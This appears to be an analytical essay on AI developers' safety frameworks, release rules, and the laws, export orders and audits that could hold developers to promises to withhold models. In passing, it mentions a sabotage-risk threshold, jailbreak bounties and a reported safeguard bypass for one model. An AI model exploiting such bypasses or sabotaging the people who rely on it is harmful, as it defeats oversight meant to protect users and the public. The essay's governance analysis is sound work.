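The leading developers' safety frameworks can require them to withhold a model, but usually only until the developer judges its safeguards good enough. A company that releases a safeguarded variant is therefore following these policies. Anthropic's framework once contained one of the firmest rules of this kind, a commitment to pause training as well as release. Since February 2026, it has required a delay in only two situations, both of which depend on Anthropic's competitors.

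### How a release rule works

A developer writes such a rule by naming a dangerous capability, testing new models for it, listing the safeguards that a model with that capability needs, and stating what it will do if those safeguards are missing. Anthropic went through these steps with Claude Opus 4.6, which it released in February 2026.

A model met the capability threshold if it could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use weapons of mass destruction. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) says that in the company's subsequent tests, Opus 4.6 showed high levels of knowledge in biology and chemistry, while an older model, Claude Sonnet 4, was noticeably weaker.

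Anthropic had two sets of safeguards, called AI Safety Levels (ASLs). Sonnet 4 had the lighter set, ASL-2, which includes refusal training and a channel for reporting vulnerabilities. Opus 4.6 had ASL-3, which includes real-time classifiers, rewards for outsiders who find jailbreaks, manual vetting of users exempt from the classifiers, and controls against theft of the model's weights.

The release rule came from the May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*. Anthropic "may deploy" a model whose capabilities are far enough below the thresholds. It may also deploy a model that has passed a threshold if the ASL-3 safeguards are in place and a further assessment confirms that the model needs nothing stronger. Anthropic could release Sonnet 4 under the first condition and Opus 4.6 under the second. Without the ASL-3 safeguards, it would have had to withhold Opus 4.6 until it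 had them or equally strong interim measures.

Under a rule like this, a developer decides whether a model and its safeguards together are safe enough to release, and never has to decide whether the model alone is too dangerous.

The developer can also meet a lower standard by limiting who can use a model. According to the changelog in the current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company decided in October 2024 that it had to put safeguards through intensive trial attacks before giving the public a model that needed ASL-3. For internal use and for sufficiently trusted customers, access controls and monitoring were enough. Well before Claude Mythos Preview existed, the policy therefore allowed the kind of restricted access that Anthropic later gave its Project Glasswing partners.

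### The commitments made in Seoul

METR introduced the idea of these policies in 2023, and Anthropic published the first one that September. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which included a promise to publish their own policies. Four more companies joined later.

In Seoul the companies agreed to define a level of risk they would consider intolerable, and committed "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep the risk below that level. The commitment covers training as well as release, but it is voluntary, and each company sets its own thresholds.

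METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve safety policies. Nine included conditions for halting deployment, and eight included conditions for halting development. The policy of Cohere, a Canadian developer that had signed the Seoul commitments, included neither.

### Four policies compared

The table compares four developers' rules. Anthropic's are from version 3.4 of its safety policy, which Anthropic (2026) still listed as current on 2 December. OpenAI's are from the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI (2026) said the framework "remains the foundation" of its approach when it published a separate document on legal compliance in May. Google DeepMind's and Meta's are from the versions that METR compared in December 2025.

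| Developer | Main rule | What it covers | Who decides | Who can amend it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | "We will delay AI development and deployment as needed", in two situations | Training and deployment | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Board, after consulting a trust |
| OpenAI | "We do not deploy" a High-capability model until its risks are "sufficiently minimized" | Release at High; development as well at Critical | OpenAI's leadership, with advice from an internal safety group | OpenAI |
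| Google DeepMind | Deploys a model that has reached a threshold only after a review accepts the safety case | Release, and some large-scale internal use | Google's own governance bodies | Google |
| Meta | "we will stop development" at the critical threshold; no release at the high one | Release at high; development as well at critical | Meta's leadership | Meta |

Meta will stop development only if a model reaches the critical threshold "and cannot be mitigated", although its policy sounds the strictest. Google DeepMind defines its thresholds as levels at which a model may pose a heightened risk of severe harm "absent mitigation measures". A safety case is a written argument, with evidence, that the measures have dealt with that risk. Both companies, like OpenAI, therefore treat safeguards as the way to make such a model releasable.

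A model that reaches OpenAI's higher threshold, Critical, needs safeguards while OpenAI is still developing it, whether or not the company plans to release it. OpenAI was following this part of its framework when it delayed Astra in August.

The policies also cover different dangers. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have thresholds for hacking, but Anthropic does not. Two of Anthropic's four thresholds concern chemical and biological weapons, and the other two concern AI systems that might sabotage the organisations relying on them and the automation of research. Anthropic could therefore withhold Mythos Preview largely because of its hacking skill and also say that its framework had not required it to. If OpenAI had built the same model, it would probably have had to rate it at least High for cybersecurity, and its framework would then have barred a release without safeguards.

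Anthropic's policy commits it to maintaining classifiers against chemical and biological weapons, so the policy required some of Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards. It did not require the cybersecurity classifiers, which were the reason Anthropic gave for thinking it could release a Mythos-class model.

### From a pause to a plan

Anthropic has published nine versions of its policy in under three years.

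| Version | Change that bears on withholding a model |
|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2023 | Anthropic will pause if it cannot put adequate safeguards in place before the next safety level |
| 2.0, October 2024 | Keeps the commitment, with more flexible tests and safeguards |
| 2.1, March 2025 | Drops a commitment to define the next level's tests in advance |
| 2.2, May 2025 | ASL-3 security no longer has to stop sophisticated insiders |
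| 3.0, February 2026 | Makes compulsory delays depend on competitors |
| 3.1, April 2026 | Clarifies that Anthropic may pause when the policy does not require it |
| 3.2, April 2026 | Lets the trust request outside reviews and approve the reviewers |
| 3.3, May 2026 | Rewrites the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons |
| 3.4, July 2026 | Rewrites the threshold for automated research |

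Anthropic's original commitment covered both development and deployment, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by GovAI, a research centre that studies AI governance. If a model was too capable for its safeguards, the company would have had to pause both until the safeguards were adequate.

Anthropic loosened many details over the next two years but kept that commitment. In 2024 it replaced predefined tests with a general requirement to show that a model was far enough from each threshold, because it thought fixed tests could miss new risks or be too cautious. It also doubled the interval between full assessments to six months. The company admitted that it had broken the exact terms of the policy's first version in small ways, such as by finishing one round of tests three days late.

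By early 2026 the thresholds had become hard to apply. On 10 February, Anthropic (2026) said that Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automated AI research, but that confidently ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required more subjective judgement than it would like. Two weeks later it published version 3.0 of its safety policy.

The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Under the industry recommendations, a developer at each threshold "should make a strong argument" that its models will not lead to catastrophe, but Anthropic says that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Anthropic sets out its own plans in a Frontier Safety Roadmap, whose goals are "not hard commitments", and explains its view of the remaining dangers in Risk Reports, which it publishes every three to six months.

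Anthropic's main reason was a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research on the best models. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had "not yet arisen" but thought it likely enough to prepare for. It also said that lists of required controls for future models had proved too rigid.

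Critics replied that the earlier policy had stated plainly when Anthropic would pause, and that people had understood the commitment as unconditional. If the company had meant to pause only when its rivals accepted similar limits, it could have said so.

The critics seem right about how the old policy read. Anthropic now writes that the previous version committed it to acceptable levels of risk "without regard to whether other frontier AI developers would do the same". A footnote did allow Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a rival passed a threshold without equivalent ones, but that exception was much narrower than making all compulsory delays depend on competitors, as the new policy does.

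Anthropic's argument for the change is serious, but the company could equally have made it in 2023, when it already had competitors. The pause commitment was valuable because it would bind Anthropic when pausing would put it at a disadvantage. The company removed the commitment before that had happened, when it was finding it harder to rule out that its models had reached the thresholds.

Anthropic followed the proper procedure when it changed its safety policy. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee in charge of the policy, propose changes. The board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees elect most of the board. Anthropic must publish a new version by the day it takes effect, so the public may get no warning.

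### When Anthropic must still delay

The remaining compulsory delays apply to "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross the threshold for automated AI research. One applies if Anthropic has such a model, or will soon have one, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. Anthropic must then delay development and deployment until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.

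In the other case, Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor that has such a model, or will soon have one, can make that argument. Anthropic must then delay until its own protections are at least as good as theirs. If a single competitor merely adopts a better safeguard, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it but "will not necessarily delay".

These rules do not cover a close race in which at least one competitor is careless. Anthropic gave this situation as its reason for rewriting the policy, and it may well be the most likely one. The company says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases too, but that is a statement of intention.

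In November 2026 Anthropic reached the threshold. Under the policy, the threshold is crossed if models could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if the company observes or expects AI progress at double the earlier rate, with automation plausibly responsible for much of the increase. Anthropic had clarified in July that steady progress would not count, even if it would have been far slower without AI.

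In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models had been low, but thought it "plausible" that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Five days later, Anthropic told investors in a stock market filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on "what we expect from future models" and on its overall rate of progress, rather than on its current models (quoted in Zinner, 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*). The day before the filing, Anthropic had said in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that it did not think that model met the threshold, though it was uncertain. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because the filing was about the direction of Anthropic's research.

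Crossing the threshold does not by itself require Anthropic to withhold a model. At this level, the company plans to fund ambitious security research, keep and analyse logs of all critical AI development, systematically assess its models' alignment, improve its own search for jailbreaks, and have outsiders review its Risk Reports. A compulsory delay would also require clear evidence about competitors, and Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell whether either situation applies.

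Outsiders would find it harder still. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic gave the evaluators extensive private data but then redacted most of the evidence they found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, but readers cannot check most of the reasoning behind them.

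Anthropic has so far been more cautious than its rules required. It held models back on its own judgement in April, with Mythos Preview, and again in November, when Amodei announced the latest delays.

### What if a rival releases first?

As with GPT-2, withholding a model gives little protection once anyone can get an equally capable one elsewhere. Several policies allow for this.

In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause to its safety framework saying that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, according to *OpenAI Updates Safety Framework, Signals Flexibility Amid AI Race*. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets conditions for such a change. OpenAI would first confirm that the risks had really changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and satisfy itself that the overall risk of severe harm would not meaningfully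 rise. It would also keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

The last condition prevents OpenAI from simply copying a careless rival, but one careless company could still lower the standard for everyone else, since OpenAI would only have to be slightly more careful than that company. OpenAI would also be judging a competitor's safeguards from outside while losing customers to that competitor, which would make it hard to be impartial.

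By contrast, if Anthropic concludes that AI systems like its own impose a high level of risk across the industry, its policy still lets it go ahead partly on the grounds that its own contribution to that risk is small. It must then publish how its models and safeguards compare with competitors', how much the comparison influenced the decision, what benefits it expects, and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If the comparison plays a major part in the decision, the board and the trust must both approve the Risk Report, whereas the board need only consult the trust on the policy itself.

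Meta's threshold depends partly on what other models can do, because it covers how far a model would "uniquely enable" someone to carry out a catastrophic attack. If a rival's public model already gives the same help, Meta's model arguably doesn't uniquely enable the attack, and Meta could find that no threshold has been reached. It would then not need to relax a rule or announce that it had done so.

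Other developers avoid this by measuring against a fixed point in the past. OpenAI compares the help a model gives a novice in making biological or chemical weapons with the help available from the tools of 2021. Google DeepMind's baseline for similar weapons is a world without generative AI. For novel weapons, Anthropic suggests imagining a world in which the best AI models are those of 2023. With a fixed baseline, a rival's release can't make a dangerous model look harmless. The developer can still release the model, but it must first admit that the model is dangerous.

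### How good must the safeguards be?

Under these policies, developers can release a model if its safeguards work, so a policy is only as strict as its test of those safeguards. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic sets a pass mark, such as a number of hours that the safeguards must withstand attack by experts.

The version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework quoted by METR requires a High-capability model to have "robust and effective safeguards that sufficiently minimize the associated risk". OpenAI said the 2025 update contained stronger requirements for what "sufficiently minimize" means. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a post on the forum LessWrong, welcomed the clearer structure but objected that the sections on safeguards generally don't specify a level of assurance, "so the PF isn't much of a commitment". The objection has merit. OpenAI's earlier rule allowed release only at "Medium"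 risk or below, which at least required the company to state a risk level that outsiders could dispute.

Anthropic's policy does set one minimum standard. Its classifiers against chemical and biological weapons must be at least as robust as its first Constitutional Classifiers, the system it introduced with ASL-3. This stops the company from weakening its protections, but a defence strong enough for a 2025 model may be too weak for a much more capable one. For the industry as a whole, Anthropic recommends safeguards that are difficult to bypass "reliably" and "sustainably", words that would allow an occasional successful jailbreak.

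Even if a model crossed the threshold for novel weapons, Anthropic would add safeguards rather than withhold it. The company plans to extend protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more kinds of request, identify the most worrying routes to a weapon, and advise policymakers on detecting them. It revised this threshold on 26 May. Two weeks later, it released Fable 5 and reported that its judgement on novel weapons was much less clear than before. The new wording probably made little difference to the release, though the timing may look suspicious, because Fable 5 already rerouted almost every biology question.

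The evidence Anthropic gathers has improved. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that in October the company met its February goal of finding jailbreaks at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounties combined. Anthropic built an automated attacker and compared the attacker's findings with those from bounties on its biological weapons classifiers between April and September. The standard is useful because it gets harder to meet as outside attackers improve. But the goal covered only chemical and biological weapons, and Anthropic assessed the result itself.

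The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate. Anthropic must obtain a full outside review only when a report covers a highly capable model and has significant redactions, or when the trust asks for one. The reviewers normally receive the report after the two executives approve it, and Anthropic asks them to comment within 30 days. They can publish their disagreement but can't stop a release. The policy therefore didn't require Anthropic to wait in June for the British AI Security Institute to finish testing Fable 5.

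## Who can enforce a promise not to release a model?

Usually nobody outside the company can enforce such a promise. American law punishes a company for lying about its plans much more readily than for changing them. Three states have passed laws that make large developers follow their own safety frameworks, but developers may rewrite those frameworks. Governments can sometimes force a model off the market, as the United States in effect did in June 2026, but that power doesn't depend on what the developer promised.

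### Contract law

Suppose a bank read in April that Anthropic did not plan to make Claude Mythos Preview generally available, and put off expensive security work as a result. Anthropic then makes the model generally available, and the bank wants to sue.

The bank has no contract with Anthropic about the model's release. In American law, a contract normally requires an exchange, in which each side gives or promises something in return for the other's promise. Anthropic posted its statement on a website, and the bank gave nothing for it. Courts sometimes enforce a promise without an exchange, under a doctrine called promissory estoppel. They can do so if the speaker should have expected people to rely on the promise, someone did, and only enforcement can avoid an injustice. But the doctrine still requires a promise, and Anthropic's words "we do not plan to" are not a promise.

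A promise worded "we will not" would give the bank a better case, though probably still a losing one. The bank would have to show that it was reasonable to plan its security around an announcement made to the general public, and that the release caused its loss, which could mean tracing a break-in to one particular model. If the bank won, the court would most likely award money, long after the model had gone public.

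A developer could bind itself by contract. A Project Glasswing partner, for instance, could have negotiated a clause that kept Mythos Preview from the public for a year, and could have asked a court to enforce it. No such clause is publicly known, and a partner that had one could waive it at any time without consulting the people whose computers the model might endanger.

### Deceptive statements to consumers

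The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer-protection agency, could act even without a contract. The law it enforces bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in commerce. Under a policy the FTC adopted in 1983, a statement is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably about something that matters to their choices. The FTC doesn't have to prove that the company meant to deceive.

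A statement of intention can be deceptive if the company already has other plans when it makes the statement. The FTC would therefore need evidence, such as internal messages, that Anthropic was preparing in April to sell Mythos Preview to everyone. The release of Claude Fable 5 wouldn't help the agency's case, because Anthropic had announced that such a release was its goal.

A firm promise is riskier for a company. Gateway Learning, which sold the *Hooked on Phonics* reading courses, told customers that it would not rent out their personal information, and then did. It settled FTC charges in 2004 and gave up the $4,608 it had earned from the rentals. Its customers, however, had handed over their information because of the promise, and it is harder to identify what anyone gave a developer because it promised to withhold a model. The closest case is probably a customer who chose the developer's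 other products because the developer seemed careful.

The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first deception of this kind. It obtains an order governing the company's conduct, and can seek penalties if the company violates it.

### Statements to investors

Investors can sue now that Anthropic's shares trade on the stock market. Rule 10b-5, the main US anti-fraud rule for securities, covers false or misleading statements that matter to people buying or selling shares. An investor must show that the company made a misleading statement knowingly or recklessly, and that the investor lost money when the truth came out.

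A developer that released a withheld model would probably earn more, so its investors might have no loss to claim. They would have a better case if the model then helped someone carry out a disastrous attack and the developer's shares fell. But that claim would cover only the investors' losses, so the victims of the attack would get nothing from it.

A 1995 law also protects listed companies when they make "forward-looking statements", which it defines to include management's plans for products. "We do not plan to release X" closely fits that definition. The company is protected if it attaches meaningful warnings that things may turn out differently, or if the investor can't prove that the company knew the statement was false. This protection does not cover statements in a company's first share offering. Even there, the Supreme Court held in *Omnicare* (2015) that a sincere opinion is not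 a false statement of fact just because it turns out to be wrong, although it can mislead if the company omits important facts about its basis. A court would probably treat a sincere plan similarly.

### Four statutes on advanced AI

A law forbidding developers to release dangerous models could have solved the problem, and two American states came close to enacting one. The California legislature passed such a ban in SB 1047 in 2024, but the governor vetoed it. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes SB 53, which the governor signed on 29 September 2025, as a less strict successor to SB 1047.

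New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in 2025 with a clause forbidding large developers to deploy a model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December but complained that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). In March 2026 she signed a replacement text without the ban. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that the new text also cut the maximum penalties by 90%, leaving them at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

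The table compares the statutes as they now stand. The EU column describes the rules for the most powerful general-purpose models.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audit duties from 1 January 2028 | Duties since 2 August 2025; enforcement powers since 2 August 2026 |
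| Does it forbid releasing a dangerous model? | No | No | No | No general ban, but the Commission can have a model restricted or withdrawn |
| Must a developer follow its own framework? | Yes | Yes | Yes, from 2028 | Not under the Act itself |
| Does it punish false statements? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, in answers to the Commission's requests for information |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million per violation | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
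| Who can bring a case | State Attorney General | State Attorney General | State Attorney General | European Commission |

The American acts share most of their wording. AGORA's copy of the California law, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a safety framework. New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* repeat the phrase. The requirement to "comply with" the framework matters most here because it lets a state enforce what was a company's voluntary policy.

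Suppose a developer's framework rules out releasing a model until an outside tester has approved the safeguards. If the developer releases the model without asking a tester, California's Attorney General can sue it for up to $1 million. But the developer could delete this requirement from its framework and then release the model. On a literal reading of the 30-day deadline for publishing changes to the framework, it could release the model first and publish the new framework afterwards.

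The penalty is also small. The law applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so the maximum for one violation is less than 0.2% of a year's revenue. The California act lets the Attorney General sue for money but doesn't mention an order to take the model down. Members of the public can't sue under the New York and Illinois acts, and only the Attorney General can recover the penalty in California. The bank that postponed its security work would have to persuade a state official to bring a case, and any penalty would go to the state.

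Anthropic's framework did not require it to withhold Mythos Preview, so the duty to comply with a framework wouldn't stop it from releasing the model.

All three states also ban "materially false or misleading" statements about catastrophic risk or how a developer manages it. The ban applies to statements on a launch page as well as those in a framework. It exempts statements that a developer made in good faith and that were reasonable at the time, which protects a developer that sincerely states a plan and later changes it.

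The definition of catastrophic risk narrows the ban further. It covers only the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion of damage. A cyberattack counts only if the model acts with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". If a criminal directs a model such as Mythos Preview at each step of an attack, the harm may fall outside the definition, and these acts might then not prohibit a false statement about that danger.

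New York and Illinois law contains one flat prohibition. From January 2027, a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in either state without filing a disclosure statement and paying a fee. The statement lists owners, addresses and people to contact, but nothing about the model's safety. In Illinois the penalty for failing to file is $1,000 a day.

Even these modest laws may not last, because Congress could override all three with a federal law. The Illinois bill passed the House by 110 votes to none, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026), and the governor signed it on 6 July despite the Trump administration's strong opposition to state regulation of AI developers (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026).

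The European Commission has much stronger powers. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Providers of such models must test them, reduce their systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. If the Commission's own evaluation raises a serious and substantiated concern, it can tell the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall the model, and fine the provider if it doesn't comply. A company with €10 billion in annual turnover could be fined €300 million.

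The Commission can use these powers even if the developer hasn't broken a promise, and a broken promise alone wouldn't justify using them. But of the four statutes, only this one lets an official make a developer's promise binding. Before demanding action, the Commission can hold talks with the provider. If the provider offers commitments to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make them binding by a formal decision. A promise to withhold a model until its safeguards improved would probably qualify.

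A voluntary code of practice accompanies the European act. Developers that sign it, as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did in 2025, agree to write a safety framework and not to release a model if they judge its systemic risk unacceptable. The Commission can question that judgement.

### The order of 12 June 2026

A government order can work much faster than any of these laws. Fable 5 had been public for three days when Anthropic received a letter from the US government at 5:21 pm Eastern time on 12 June 2026. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter ordered the company to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including its own employees. Anthropic shut off both models for everyone that evening.

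The government used export controls, which restrict the sale of sensitive goods and technology abroad. American export rules can treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export, which explains how the order could apply to people in Anthropic's offices. Even this order was not strictly a ban on release, because it did not forbid Americans to use the models, and a developer that could verify its users' citizenship could have kept serving Americans.

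A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the letter. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) called the order unprecedented, and *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a note to clients from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, describes it as the first known use of export controls of this kind. Anyone who wilfully breaks export controls risks up to 20 years in prison, a much harsher punishment than a $1 million civil penalty.

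The letter did not explain the security concern in detail. InfoQ (2026) cites reports that the security team at Amazon, Anthropic's main cloud computing backer, had told the White House about a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic said that the government had given it only verbal evidence, and that the technique was essentially to ask the model to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws.

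Anthropic obeyed the order but disputed it. It argued that if the government withdrew every model with a narrow bypass, developers could hardly release anything new. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a statutory process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research and found no risks beyond those other public models also posed. He told reporters that "pretty much nobody in the cybersecurity industry" believed the order had a factual basis. He was then an executive at an AI security company, so he knew the field well but had a commercial interest in it. The letter gave no details, so outsiders had little government information to weigh against his view.

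The models came back in stages. David Sacks, a technology adviser to President Trump, had written that the administration hoped Anthropic would fix the problem so that Fable could return to general release. On 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that its work had "yielded significant progress", O'Brien (2026) reported for the Associated Press in *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*. The government let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers, but Fable 5, which has more safeguards, stayed offline. Restoring Mythos 5 first makes sense if the government trusted the selected users more than the safeguards.

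In a second letter, on 30 June, Lutnick told Anthropic that a licence was "no longer required" to export the Mythos or Fable models, according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). By then Anthropic had built a classifier against the reported technique, and the company restored access the next day.

The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reports that the department acted after Anthropic agreed to security commitments. Unlike a statement on a launch page, these commitments were made to the department, which could presumably bring back the licence requirement if Anthropic broke them. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the result "a fragile truce".

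The government removed Fable 5 after Anthropic released it openly, although Anthropic had not promised to withhold it. The government could use the same power against a developer that broke such a promise, but only if officials saw a threat to national security and chose to act.

### The approved customers for GPT-5.6

Two weeks later, OpenAI restricted a model without being ordered to. On 26 June it announced GPT-5.6, whose most powerful version is called Sol, and said that at the government's request it would start with a small group of partners. O'Brien reported that there were roughly 20 partners and that OpenAI had not named any. OpenAI also said that Sol did not cross the company's risk threshold, so its safety framework apparently didn't require the restriction.

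Accounts of the government's role differ. OpenAI wrote that the partners' participation "has been shared with the government", which could mean only that officials received a list. But *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns* (McNeal, 2026) cites a report in The Information that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told staff the government would be "approving access customer by customer". O'Brien also described the customers as approved by the administration. Altman's reported words are probably the better guide to how the arrangement worked, because he was explaining it to the staff who had to run it.

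An executive order that Trump signed earlier in June set up a framework for the government to examine advanced models for up to 30 days before release. The order described participation as voluntary, and officials had not finished designing the framework. As far as outsiders could tell, OpenAI could legally refuse the request. But the government had shut off the best models of OpenAI's main rival two weeks before, so refusing would have been risky. OpenAI said it didn't want this kind of access process to become "the long-term default" and expected to release the model more widely within weeks.

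Lori Trahan, a Democratic congresswoman who has co-written a bill to regulate AI, objected that the administration was deciding company by company who could use the newest models: "No law. No process. No oversight." Her complaint also applies to the order against Anthropic. Because officials didn't have to publish a standard or hold a hearing, they could act within days, but neither developers nor the public could predict which model the government would hold back next, or for how long.

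### Who would notice a broken promise?

Anyone can see that a model is on general sale, but other breaches are much easier to hide. A developer could use a model internally after promising to pause it, give more partners access than it had said it would, or announce that its safeguards had met a condition when its own tests showed otherwise. Someone inside the company has to notice such breaches and be free to disclose them or able to stop them.

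In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) committed Anthropic to giving a team of outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". They would check whether the company kept to its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess both its training process and its finished models. The work had begun by the end of November.

Having evaluators work among a developer's staff is a large change from ordinary outside review. For METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which examined Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, the reviewers saw a version of the report that included five passages withheld from the public, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. They depended on Anthropic to choose the documents and answer their questions. Evaluators who work among the staff are more likely to notice something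 that nobody thought to show them.

Amodei compares the arrangement to banking, where government supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's employees. Those supervisors have legal powers over the bank, whereas Anthropic's evaluators have access because Anthropic grants it, and Amodei does not describe them as having the power to block a release. METR, which he gave as an example of a suitable evaluator, wrote in an earlier post, *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, that it had not meant to claim to be "providing meaningful oversight or accountability". Amodei wants governments to require other leading companies to admit evaluators as well, and he wrote in November that a White House accord had since recommended similar steps.

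From 2028, Illinois will require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that neither California nor New York requires this. The auditor must have access to everything reasonably necessary, including unredacted versions of documents the developer has published. The developer may require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises and may restrict note-taking. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result, but the developer still chooses and pays the auditor.

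An auditor could report that a developer had released a model in breach of its own framework. The developer would then have 30 days to publish a redacted copy of the report and send it to the Attorney General. Because audits are annual, this could easily happen many months after the release.

Employees can report dangers sooner. California forbids developers to punish staff for reporting a violation of SB 53 or a specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk. The protection covers reports to the Attorney General, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. If a worker sues over retaliation and shows that the report contributed to it, the company must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have acted the same way without the report. SB 53 also requires large developers to run an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to the person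 who made the report, and share reports with directors every quarter, although Davis Wright Tremaine presents such a channel as an Illinois improvement on California's law. New York's act has no whistleblower provisions.

SB 53's special whistleblower protection covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A salesperson who learned that the company was about to offer a withheld model to everyone would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. Even a safety researcher who reported that the company was about to break a promise made on its website would have this protection only if the researcher had reasonable cause to believe that the release was seriously dangerous or violated the act. The act doesn't list journalists among the people a worker may tell.

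The company's board can both see the evidence and stop the release. Anthropic's directors could tell the chief executive to withhold a model, and their legal duties give them some room to do so. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance the shareholders' financial interests against a stated public benefit and the interests of people the company affects. They could give up revenue to keep a promise, or decide that a release would do more good than harm. Under Delaware law, which governs Anthropic, only shareholders can sue the directors for striking the wrong balance, and in a listed company those suing must together hold at least 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less.

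## Should a developer promise never to release a model?

For most models, a developer probably should not make this promise. The main arguments for it are good reasons to withhold a model for a while, but few models are both dangerous enough and hard enough for others to match to justify withholding them forever. Even for those few, the promise would not reduce the risks of using the model inside the company. None of the developers discussed so far has made such a promise, so the evidence comes from weaker statements and from theory.

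### The case for "never"

A promise never to release a model is easy to check. If Anthropic had said in April that it would never offer the public a Mythos-class model, anyone could have seen in June that it had broken the promise. It tied the release to safeguards instead, so its critics had to argue about the quality of classifiers that only a few outsiders had tested.

A promise never to release a model is easy to check, but that doesn't make it likely to last. It becomes harder to keep each time a rival sells something similar, and outsiders can rarely enforce it. Anthropic's earlier commitment to pause was also firm, and the company dropped it after less than three years. A promise to withhold a model for one year is more modest but more believable, because the company can roughly foresee what it will give up.

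A promise never to release a model can also benefit the developer. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) points out that a developer that keeps control of its model protects its subscription revenue, its usage data and its influence over the products others build. It gets these benefits whether or not the restriction makes anyone safer, so a promise never to publish weights is weak evidence of good motives.

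An indefinite promise would also spare a developer from deciding when its safeguards are good enough. A company loses revenue every week it holds back a finished model, and it usually decides for itself when to release it. In June, Anthropic said that nobody had yet developed the necessary safeguards, and only a week later it announced that it had them. If it had ruled out a release, its staff would have had no such decision to rush. The same pressure might still have tempted them to judge a new model slightly less capable than the one they had promised to withhold, so that they could release it.

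OpenAI's experience with Astra supports both sides. In August the company could not rule out that the model had critical hacking abilities. On 1 September it concluded in *Path to Astra* that the model did have them, because with the right tools Astra could find unknown flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Astra was the first model to get OpenAI's highest rating for this danger, and the company responded by preparing stronger safeguards for a release.

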